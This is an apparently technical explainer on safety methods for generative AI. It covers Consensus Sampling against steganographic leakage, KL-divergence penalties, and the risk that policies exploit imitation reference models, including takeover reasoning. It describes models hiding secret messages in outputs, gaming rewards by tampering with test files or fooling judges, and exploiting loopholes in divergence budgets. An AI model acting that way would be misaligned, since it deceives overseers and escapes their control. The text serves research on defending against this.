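If two models hardly overlap, one solution is to return nothing. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai et al., 2025) presents a method that does this. It combines n models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The operator also sets R, the maximum number of attempts.

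1. Pick one of the n models at random and draw a complete output y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to y.
3. Accept y with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all n.
4. If y fails, start again. After R failures, abstain.

If three models, two of them safe, give an output probabilities of 2%, 3% and 4%, the acceptance probability is 2.5/3, or 83%. If the probabilities are 0%, 0% and 90%, the acceptance probability is zero, so an output that only one model can produce is never accepted.

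The risk bound follows from step 3. The chance of drawing y on any attempt is the average of all n probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average and leaves the average of the s lowest. This can't exceed the average over the safe models, whichever they are. With at most R attempts,

risk ≤ R × the average risk of the safest s models.

Let Z be the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to each output. Z is the chance that an attempt succeeds, so the abstention rate is (1 − Z)^R. If two safe models out of three overlap by 20%, then Z is at least 10% however the third behaves. The table shows the case where Z is exactly 10%.

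| Maximum attempts R | Abstention rate | Most that the risk can be multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 |
| 5 | 59% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 35% | 6.5 |
| 44 | 1% | 9.9 |

The multiplier stays below R because a later attempt happens only if the earlier ones fail. It also stays below 1/Z, which is 10 here, but the bound of R is still useful because it holds even when Z is unknown. Kalai and his co-authors prove that no method can abstain less often without weakening the worst-case cap.

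The method also limits how much information an unsafe model can convey through the output. The paper proves that the unsafe models' entire influence is equivalent to choosing one of R outputs drawn in advance from the safe models, or abstaining. This choice among R + 1 options can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is about 2.3 bits for R = 4.

### Hidden messages in images

Kalai and his co-authors tested the method on images that carried secret messages. All three sources used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as sequences of tokens, with 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two ran the model normally, while the third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in its choice of tokens. The images looked normal, but a decoder with the key recovered the number from all 150 images that the third source made.

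The table gives results for the 30 prompts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Abstained | Returned an image with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 0% (0–12%) | 33% (17–53%) |
| Consensus Sampling, R = 1 | 37% (20–56%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus Sampling, R = 2 | 23% (10–42%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus Sampling, R = 3 | 10% (2–27%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus Sampling, R = 4 | 0% (0–12%) | 0% (0–12%) |

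The plain mixture picks one of the three sources at random, so its 33% follows from the design and wasn't measured. With only 30 prompts, the experiment on its own can't rule out a failure rate of several per cent, but the theorem caps the rate far below that. The chance that an ordinary image carries a particular 20-digit number is about 1 in 10^20, and four attempts raise it at most fourfold.

The setting was also unusually favourable. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. For a given prompt and key, the third source put all its probability on one sequence of tokens, which the ordinary model was extremely unlikely to produce. Under these conditions Z is one half, and the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, all within the confidence intervals. The experiment, which the paper calls a sanity check, confirms that the method works as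 the theory predicts, but it does not show that separately trained models would overlap enough to be useful.

A second, synthetic test used strings of 64 bits and hidden messages of 1 to 16 bits. The method suppressed long messages much more strongly than short ones. A one-bit message appears in half of all safe outputs by chance, so a ratio cap does little to remove it.

### When safe models rarely agree

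Overlap can shrink quickly as outputs get longer. Suppose that at each token, two models differ only in that each gives 5% of its probability to tokens the other never uses. Their overlap is 95% on one token but only 0.95^200, or about 0.0035%, on a 200-token reply. Consensus Sampling with s = 1 would need about 20,000 attempts to answer half the time, and the risk could then be about 14,000 times the safer model's.

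Real models may do better than this. Kalai and his co-authors point out that a good model tends to continue the text's existing style, so an early difference in punctuation doesn't have to recur at every sentence. Overlap is also more likely when there are few possible answers, as with a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. But an essay or a long program has so many acceptable versions that two excellent models may almost never produce the same one.

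The paper suggests designing systems for overlap, for example by having large models give short hints to a small model that is unlikely to hide harmful content. The small model would write the output, and the large ones could check it. The hints would bring back some of the problems of trusted editing, since a misleading hint could influence what the small model writes.

Repeated use weakens the guarantee too. With R = 4, an unsafe model can leak at most 2.3 bits in one call, but 29 calls could leak the whole 67-bit credit card number. An AI agent that makes hundreds of calls in one task would need a limit on the total leakage, and the method doesn't provide one.

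The method also can't remove a fault that the safe models share. If every model writes the same insecure code 5% of the time, their agreement makes that code easy to accept. Even separately developed models share many errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had four language models from different families answer the same questions. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, but only 77% of the time on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 70% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. These models voted on answers and didn't compare probabilities, but the results show that agreement can be weak evidence of a correct answer on hard questions.

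The operator may also be wrong about s. With three models and s = 2, suppose two unsafe models both assign a harmful output a probability of 100% and the safe one assigns it zero. Two-thirds of the draws then produce that output, and each is accepted with a probability of 75%. The risk bound doesn't apply here because it assumes two safe models.

### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that frequent abstention makes Consensus Sampling impractical for ordinary work. It proposes an alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, which keeps the rejected outputs. If every attempt fails, the algorithm takes the candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to s of them. It then sums each candidate's probabilities under the models, leaving out the s lowest, and returns the candidate with the largest total.

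They tested both methods in simulations, repeating each experiment 8,000 times. They based the safe models' probabilities on the outputs of three Qwen models and altered these to represent unsafe models. Their "safe rate" is the share of all cases in which the final response came from a safe model. In the table, the share from unsafe models is the remainder after subtracting safe responses and abstentions.

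| Setting | Method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half unsafe | Consensus | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Fewer than half unsafe | Reliable Consensus | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Half unsafe | Consensus | 16% | 12% | 73% |
| Half unsafe | Reliable Consensus | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable Consensus | 68% | 32% | 0% |

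Much of what Cui and colleagues describe as a fivefold increase in safety comes from counting abstentions as failures. In two of the three settings, Reliable Consensus Sampling returned a response from an unsafe model about twice as often as Consensus Sampling did. The responses it gave were still safer on average, especially under collusion, where 68% came from safe models, compared with under 10% of those Consensus Sampling gave. The better choice depends on whether a missing answer is worse than a bad one. The test also recorded only which model produced each response, and an unsafe model can produce a harmless one.

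Cui and colleagues prove upper limits on the risk of their method, Reliable Consensus Sampling. But Kalai and his co-authors' optimality theorem implies that any method that always answers has a worst-case ratio of at least 1/Z, which grows without limit as the overlap shrinks. Reliable Consensus Sampling always answers, so it can't keep a fixed cap for models with arbitrarily little overlap. Cui and colleagues also add a feedback step that uses responses later found to be unsafe to identify the models responsible. This step was right about 90% of the time in their simulations, but it works only if someone discovers the harm.

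When the operator already knows which model to trust, a simpler way to ensure the user gets an answer is to run Consensus Sampling on the capable and trusted models with s = 1, and let the trusted model answer whenever the method abstains. The R attempts contribute at most R times the trusted model's probability for any output, and the fallback adds at most that probability once more, so the cap rises only from R to R + 1, however little the models overlap. If they hardly overlap, though, nearly every answer will come from the trusted model alone.

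## Penalising divergence from the trusted policy in training

Most of the methods above intervene each time the capable policy acts. Developers can avoid this by training the capable policy to stay close to the trusted one. This is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the trusted policy, usually called the reference policy, is often the same model before RLHF, when it had only learned to imitate example answers.

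### The best policy under a penalty

Training with the penalty maximises

average proxy reward − β KL(π‖τ).

The average is over π's own outputs, and β is the price, in points of reward, of each nat of divergence from the trusted policy τ. If r(y) is the proxy reward of output y, the best policy is

π*(y) = τ(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange the formula as r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/τ(y)) + β ln Z and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

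β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

An output that the trusted policy never produces therefore keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. This protection is weaker for language models because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, they usually give every token some probability, although the probability of a whole reply can be extremely small.

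Outputs with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the trusted policy, because the formula multiplies them by the same factor. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) also derives this result. Suppose a test gives one point to any program that passes, and the trusted model passes honestly 20% of the time and by tampering with the test 1% of the time. The best policy then passes honestly 20 times as often as it cheats, however weak the penalty. But if the problem is so hard that the trusted model passes honestly only 0.01% of the time and still tampers 1% of the time, the best policy cheats 100 times as often as it passes honestly.

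The result can be very sensitive to β. In the trading example used for quantilizers, market manipulation scores 100 and the honest plans score 2, 5 and 8.

| β | Chance of manipulation | Average honest profit |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 3.8 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 3.8 |
| 20 | 11% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 94% | 0.3 |

At β = 42, the system manipulates the market 1% of the time and earns an average honest profit of 3.9. A 10% quantilizer takes the same 1% risk but earns 7.9. The penalty does worse here because a β high enough to limit the effect of a score of 100 also makes the differences between 2, 5 and 8 almost irrelevant.

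### A fixed penalty and a fixed budget

A large enough reward outweighs any fixed penalty. A system that manipulated the market every time would diverge from the trusted policy by ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. At β = 50 the penalty is 345 points, far more than the 100-point reward for manipulation. If a flaw in the score raised that reward to 1,000 points, the best policy would manipulate the market almost every time.

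A fixed budget doesn't have this weakness. With a budget of 1 nat, the rare-event bound limits the probability of manipulation to 22%, however high manipulation scores. The best policy within a budget still has the exponential form above, but β rises with the reward to keep the divergence within the limit.

When Cohen and colleagues trained a language model with a fixed penalty, the penalty no longer restrained the model once it found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a penalty strong enough to do so stopped it from learning at all. They switched to a divergence budget for the whole conversation. At each token, the network sets how much of the remaining budget to use, and the software mixes the network's proposed distribution with the trusted model's in the proportion that uses that amount.

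### Why the measure of distance matters

KL(π‖τ) is very sensitive to new outputs that the trusted policy would avoid, but much less sensitive to the loss of outputs it would produce. Suppose the trusted policy solves a problem in ten equally likely ways, and training leaves only one. KL(π‖τ) is then ln 10, or 2.3 nats, while KL(τ‖π) is infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) found this kind of loss in a model trained on competition mathematics. The model dropped valid lines of reasoning with little increase in the KL(π‖τ) penalty, and its performance fell.

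Other measures are worse for safety. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outputs, and equals one minus their overlap. It depends on how much probability moves, but not on where it goes. Suppose the human traders never manipulate the market, and the limit on total variation is 10%. The highest-scoring policy within this limit moves ten percentage points of probability from the savings account, the plan with the lowest score, to manipulation. Under any finite KL budget, the probability of manipulation would stay at zero.

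Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens in general, even with a perfect trusted policy. Under a limit on total variation, the optimal policy raises the probability only of actions that maximise expected reward. If any other action had gained probability, moving a little of that gain to a reward-maximising action would raise the expected reward without increasing the distance, so the policy would not have been optimal.

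### How heavy-tailed errors defeat the penalty

Developers use the KL penalty mainly to limit the effect of errors in the proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if enormous errors are not rare enough. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

They treat the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. For example, a quantity is heavy-tailed if that chance is 1/x³ and light-tailed if it is e^−x.

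With a heavy-tailed reward, the following construction gains about c points or more for almost no divergence:

1. Choose a high threshold t.
2. Make every output that scores above t likelier by the same factor, until together they have probability c/t.
3. Scale all other outputs down to make room.

The average rises by at least about c because outputs worth over t points now appear c/t of the time. The divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor in step 2. The table shows the divergence for a gain of c = 10 points.

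| Threshold t | New probability of scores above t | KL if the tail is 1/t³ | KL if the tail is e^−t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the heavy-tailed case, the divergence falls towards zero as the threshold rises. Because c can be any number, the policy can gain unlimited proxy reward while barely diverging from the trusted policy. If the true value is light-tailed, a divergence near zero leaves its average almost unchanged, so the policy is no better than the trusted one. The formula for the best policy also fails, because Z is infinite.

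A cap on the probability ratio would block this construction. At a threshold of 1,000, step 2 makes the top-scoring outputs ten million times more likely, but this barely increases the KL penalty because those outputs are still rare.

The penalty works much better when the true value and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case the best policy's average true value grows without limit as β falls towards zero, provided the true value has no upper limit. Independence is essential. If only mediocre answers receive scoring errors, and these errors average zero, the highest scores go mostly to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting harder for score doesn't produce excellent answers.

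Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two open ones based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with both models, and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling alone. The scores looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 points while diverging by 13.35 nats. With the same divergence, a policy could produce only the top-scoring 1 in 600,000 of its usual outputs.

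These results are reassuring about the two models tested, but the search covered only a tiny share of possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also think that error and true value are probably not independent in practice, so light tails alone don't make the penalty reliable. They conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain RLHF's success. However, the theorem shows only that useless policies with a high proxy reward exist, and training may not find them.

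A bounded reward rules out this failure. Reasoning models often learn from such a reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. But bounding a reward that should be heavy-tailed creates a different error. For example, a stock-trading agent with bounded rewards gets the same reward for any loss beyond the limit, whether large or ruinous.

### When similar actions lead to very different states

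In tasks with many steps, a policy can stay close to the trusted one at every step and still end up in very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulation of blood glucose control. The proxy reward favoured saving money on insulin, so the trained policy tended to give slightly less than the trusted policy did. The patient's glucose level ended up far outside the healthy range.

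Their general proof uses a simple system with a good state and a bad one. Suppose the trusted policy has a 1% chance at each step of falling permanently into the bad state, and the new policy a 2% chance. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, the share of time in the bad state rises from about a half to about two-thirds. The divergence is only 0.004 nats per step in the good state. With chances of 0.1% and 0.2% and a run ten times as long, the outcome changes just as much, but the divergence per step is ten times smaller.

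A proxy reward that favours the bad state can therefore outweigh the penalty, even if it agrees with the true reward well enough elsewhere to be a reasonable proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this problem affects a broad family of measures, including KL, and that rescaling the penalty doesn't solve it. But their penalty is an average per step. The total divergence in this example is about 0.2 nats in both versions, which is another reason to track the total.

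They propose comparing how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. Their measure, the chi-squared divergence χ², is the average of

(new frequency / trusted frequency) − 1

over the new policy's visits. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the trusted policy, and measure each reward's gain in its own standard deviations under that policy. Then

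true gain ≥ (1/ρ) (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)).

Suppose the correlation ρ is 0.8 and χ² is 1. A proxy gain of 0.8 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. A proxy gain of 0.5 gives a bound of −0.125, so the policy may be worse than the trusted one. The proof separates out the part of the proxy reward that the true reward doesn't explain, which has variance 1 − ρ² under the trusted policy. The square root in the bound is the most this part's average can shift for a given χ².

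χ² uses the probability ratio rather than its logarithm, so it grows much more than KL divergence when rare outputs become common. Raising an output's probability from 0.1% to 22% gives a KL divergence of 1 nat but a χ² of about 48. In the 1/t³ example above, the threshold of a million gives a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats and a χ² of about 100 million.

The bound concerns average reward, so it doesn't rule out a rare disaster. The developer has to estimate the correlation with a true reward that is hard to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that in some cases no policy can raise the bound above zero, even though a better policy exists.

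They tested the idea in five environments, using a neural network to estimate how the visited states and actions differed from the trusted policy's. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using each method's best penalty strength. Higher values are better.

| Environment | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
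| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 |

Without a penalty, the trained policy did much worse than the trusted one in every environment. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy reward was average speed, and the trained cars blocked motorway entrances, which let traffic already on the road move faster. A KL penalty on actions prevented these failures, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks the policy trained with it did little or no better than the trusted policy.

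For glucose, most of the further gain came from comparing states, since a KL penalty on states and actions scored −48.9. The results make every method look somewhat better than it would in practice, because the penalty strength was chosen to maximise the true reward, which a developer would not normally know.

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalising divergence in actions is equivalent to penalising divergence in visited states, because the reply is the only action. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between them to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

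### Keeping, moving or dropping the reference

Recent recipes for training reasoning models differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, where a program checks the answer. Dropping it lets a model move further from its starting point. The Kimi team kept the penalty to make training more stable.

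*Scaling Up RL* (2025) also keeps the penalty, because it preserves variety in the model's outputs and reduces overfitting to misleading rewards. The paper argues that the case for removing the penalty often applies to models that have not yet learned from example answers. But the penalty can dominate the objective and slow learning as training continues, so the recipe periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same when training a model to reason more briefly, so that the model doesn't suddenly learn to stop too early.

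A moving reference slows the policy's change without limiting the total change. Ackermann and colleagues show that n rounds with a penalty of β give the same best policy as one round with a penalty of β/n. In the trading example, five rounds at β = 50 would raise the chance of manipulation from 0.1% to 94%. A developer who relies on the penalty for safety therefore needs to keep the original trusted policy as the reference.

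Moving the reference can still improve true performance. When Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summarising Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model hardly changed, going from 82.5% to 82.0%. Weakening a fixed penalty did not match the Pythia result, so the formula for the best policy doesn't fully describe what training does.

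### Effects on accuracy and reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without doing what the designers want. Whether a penalty does more good than harm depends partly on how easy the reward is to hack. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on school maths problems, with rewards from either a program that checked the answer or another small language model acting as a judge. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

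| Training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the program, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 percentage points and barely lowered the larger model's. With the judge, it raised the larger model's accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%, although each method was run only once. Models trained without a penalty had learned to fool the judge, for example with excessive brackets and new formatting tags.

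Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a gradient penalty, which discourages policies whose reward changes sharply when their parameters change slightly. It was the most accurate method in all four tests. But it doesn't keep the policy near a trusted one, so it doesn't limit rare outputs as the KL penalty does.

*CARE-RFT* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Models trained without the KL penalty improved more on a maths benchmark, but those trained with it kept more of their factual accuracy and were better at estimating when they might be wrong. The paper attributes the smaller maths gains to the penalty growing without limit as the trusted policy's probability for a token approaches zero. This discourages new kinds of reasoning as well as new kinds of harm.

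In other experiments, the penalty did almost nothing to prevent hacking. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter model arithmetic problems to solve in code, but the model could also earn the reward by editing the file that tested its answer. The reference model had learned from demonstrations, 10% of which cheated in this way. The hacking rate was above 96% both with no penalty and with β at 0.001 or 0.01.

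Damani and colleagues explain that a hacked output can reuse many of the tokens and patterns that the reference model favours, so its divergence is low. The divergence penalty also had a very small weight. If the reference model tampered with the test once in 1,000 attempts, tampering every time would add 6.9 nats of divergence. At β = 0.01, that is a penalty of 0.07 points, compared with a reward of 1. A much stronger penalty might have worked, but it would also have made it harder to learn honest solutions that the reference model rarely found.

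One method trained a second network to distinguish the model's outputs from the demonstrations, and gave a higher reward for correct outputs that looked like demonstrations. This cut the hacking rate to 1%, even though some of the demonstrations included cheating.

Larger values of β don't always help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested four values from 0.001 to 0.1 when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a language-model judge. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every setting.

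A policy can also keep the divergence low by changing only the tokens that determine its reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The paper argues that the divergence penalty favours changing only the final answer, because changing the reasoning throughout would increase the penalty at every step. The model can therefore learn to give the same answer every time while its reasoning stays close to the reference model's.

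The penalty limits how much a policy changes, not the direction of the change (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 2026), so it can also block improvements. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training with little or no penalty reduced hacking below the level expected from the reference model's own mix of accepted answers. Raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty had pulled the policy back towards the reference model's mix, which helps only when that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

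## When the trusted policy is a learned imitation

In RLHF, a KL penalty needs a probability for every output the policy might produce, and people can't supply those numbers. Developers therefore usually train a reference model to predict what trusted people would write, and penalise the policy's distance from that model instead. Cohen and colleagues show that this substitution can undo the guarantee, because a policy can stay close to a good imitation of trusted people while doing things those people never would.

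### Close to the model but far from the people

Let the people's policy be h, the model that imitates them τ, and the capable policy π. Training τ makes KL(h‖τ) small. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) explains that this is equivalent to maximising the probability that τ gives to the recorded actions. The penalty keeps KL(π‖τ) small. For safety we want KL(π‖h) to be small, but *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that a learner with only demonstrations can't calculate it.

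Suppose a support agent can answer a customer politely or insult them. The people being imitated never insult anyone, the model trained to imitate them gives an insult a probability of 1%, and the capable policy copies the model exactly.

| Divergence | Value |
|---|---|
| KL(people‖model) | 0.01 nats |
| KL(policy‖model) | 0 |
| KL(policy‖people) | Infinite |

Cohen and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how small the first two divergences are. With a budget of 1 nat, the rare-event bound would let the policy insult 36% of customers. A ratio cap has the same weakness because it multiplies the model's probability, so a cap of 10 would allow insults 10% of the time.

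Training does little to remove the last 1% of probability from something that never happens, because that 1% adds only 0.01 nats per customer to the model's loss. Giving zero probability to something that happens even once makes the loss infinite, so a good predictor keeps a little probability on anything it can't exclude. These outputs stay rare and do limited harm when the model writes the replies itself, but an optimiser can find them and make them common.

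### How a simple behaviour stays possible

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction, which takes a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could be generating the people's actions. Each program's starting weight halves for every extra bit of length, then rises or falls according to how well the program predicts the record.

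The proof then runs as follows:

1. Choose an event that has never happened before and is easy to describe, such as the first message of a new year.
2. Take any program in the mixture and write a variant that behaves identically until the event, then does whatever earns nearly the most reward.
3. Count the extra bits. The variant needs a description of the event, a description of the reward, a number that says how much reward to aim for, and some fixed code for the search. Call the total Δ.
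4. Compare the weights. Until the event, the variant and the original make the same predictions, so no data can separate them. The variant keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight.
5. Let the event happen. All the variants now predict reward-seeking, so the mixture gives any continuation at least 2^−Δ times the probability that a reward-seeking policy would.

A policy that seeks reward after the event therefore diverges from the predictor by at most Δ bits (about 0.69Δ nats) in total over all its later actions, however many there are. The bound doesn't depend on the people's own behaviour, so it holds even if they would never act this way.

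Suppose Δ is 1,000 bits, or 693 nats. A budget that averages 0.01 nats per token would add up to this after about 69,000 tokens. The policy can imitate the model until then, using none of the budget, and use all of it when the event arrives. A fixed penalty of 0.01 points per nat would subtract about 7 points, once. If reward-seeking gained one extra point on each later task, it would make up for the penalty after about seven tasks.

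The theorem matters for safety only if getting nearly maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could secure maximum reward permanently by taking control of the reward signal and preventing people from intervening. They assume that no safe strategy earns as much reward and that the agent is clever enough to find the takeover strategy.

### Why more data helps so slowly

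In the theorem, a larger record of human behaviour supports a larger budget only by using up simple events, so that the simplest one remaining takes longer to describe. The larger record also makes the predictor more accurate, but that accuracy does not itself increase the budget the theorem supports.

This happens very slowly. Every step is new when it arrives, so "it is now step T" can always serve as the event. Describing T takes little more than log₂ T bits, so doubling the length of the record raises the bound by only about one bit, or 0.7 nats. Some large numbers, such as 10^100, have much shorter descriptions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. That result includes events far beyond any real system's lifetime, so the logarithm is probably the better practical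 guide.

They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that their enormous datasets don't contain.

### The teacher that learned to say nothing

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on a conversation between a teacher and a student. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, without chat training, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference model for the teacher. The capable policy wrote the teacher's lines. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens and had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

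The teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to send empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Short turns also left room for more replies, and so more reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher could establish this pattern reliably, and it also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it used nearly its whole budget on this strategy but succeeded only some of the time.

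GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that each side won, with the first-named policy's share first.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model and 20-nat policy | 88.7% to 11.3% | 96.0% to 4.0% |
| Reference model and 10-nat policy | 84.7% to 15.3% | 71.0% to 29.0% |
| 10-nat policy and 20-nat policy | 82.3% to 17.7% | 85.7% to 14.3% |

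The first few empty messages used much of the budget, but later ones used little. Language models continue patterns, so once the policy had added several empty messages to the transcript, the reference model also assigned high probability to more of them.

Human teachers would rarely stay silent for a whole conversation. If they did so in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations, a policy that always stayed silent would be more than 10 nats from them. Cohen and colleagues think the true share is lower than that, although they had no data to check. If they are right, the budget limited the policy's distance from the imitation model but not from the human teachers.

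### Total divergence and divergence per token

A budget of 10 nats spread over 256 tokens is about 0.04 nats per token, and 20 nats is about 0.08. At either budget, the policy might seem to hardly differ from the reference model.

Cohen and colleagues also trained the policies on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average budget per token. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, whereas it should have fallen if the average per token determined behaviour. The switch to empty messages uses budget only once, so a longer conversation leaves more text after it.

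Some training recipes still average the divergence over the length of the output. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which presents a language model for research on catalysts, divides each output's estimated divergence by its number of tokens before applying the penalty, so the same switch is penalised less in a longer output. A switch that adds 20 nats of divergence raises the average by about 0.08 nats per token in a 256-token output and by about 0.008 in a 2,560-token one.

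### How far the evidence reaches

The experiment supports the claims that a predictor leaves simple behaviour possible and that an optimiser can exploit this while staying close to the predictor. It doesn't test whether nearly optimal behaviour is simple in general, because sending nothing is simple whatever the reward. Solomonoff induction can't be computed, and real networks resemble it only loosely. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their reference model and training were too weak to test the full theorem.

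Nobody appears to have published a replication with a newer model. The tampering experiments by Damani and colleagues are related, but their reference model had learned to cheat from its demonstrations. Today's models and training methods are far stronger than those of 2024, so the silent-teacher result is a poor guide to how large the effect is now.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that ordinary preference training with a KL penalty, when well tuned, stayed stable on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Divergence from the reference model rose early and then slowly, and the largest model used only a small KL budget. Training that rewarded varied outputs and had no reference model was much less stable. These results show that the penalty is useful in practice, but they provide little evidence about an agent that can plan around it over a long run.

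The theorem also doesn't imply that an imitation is dangerous by itself. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of people could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each one fails. One of the six is also about the simplicity of optimal behaviour. Their conclusion is compatible with the theorem, because a tiny probability of a bad action matters much more once an optimiser searches for that action.

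### Using the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to replace the usual imitator with a pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the people what to do.

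Suppose three models of a human teacher are plausible.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 90% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Ask a question | 10% | 19% | 10% | 10% |
| Say nothing | 0% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask the people for help | | | | 10% |

An equal average of the three models would output nothing 2% of the time, which an optimiser could exploit. The pessimistic imitator never does this, because Model 1 gives an empty output zero probability.

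If one of the plausible models is the true one, the lowest probability ℓ(y) can't exceed the people's own probability h(y). For any policy π, it follows that

π(y)/ℓ(y) ≥ π(y)/h(y) for every output y, so KL(π‖ℓ) ≥ KL(π‖h).

The pessimistic imitator never gives y a higher probability than the people do, so ℓ(y) ≤ h(y). Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the people, and a policy with a finite budget can't do anything the people would never do. The same inequality also works for a ratio cap, because a policy that gives y a probability of at most r times ℓ(y) also gives it at most r times h(y).

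In some situations no complete policy fits the budget, because the plausible models agree on too little. The optimiser then needs to be able to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving zero reward to any run that stops without an action, so that the policy acts whenever the constraint allows. Consensus Sampling abstains for a similar reason, but in their method a person supplies the missing action.

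### What asking for help costs

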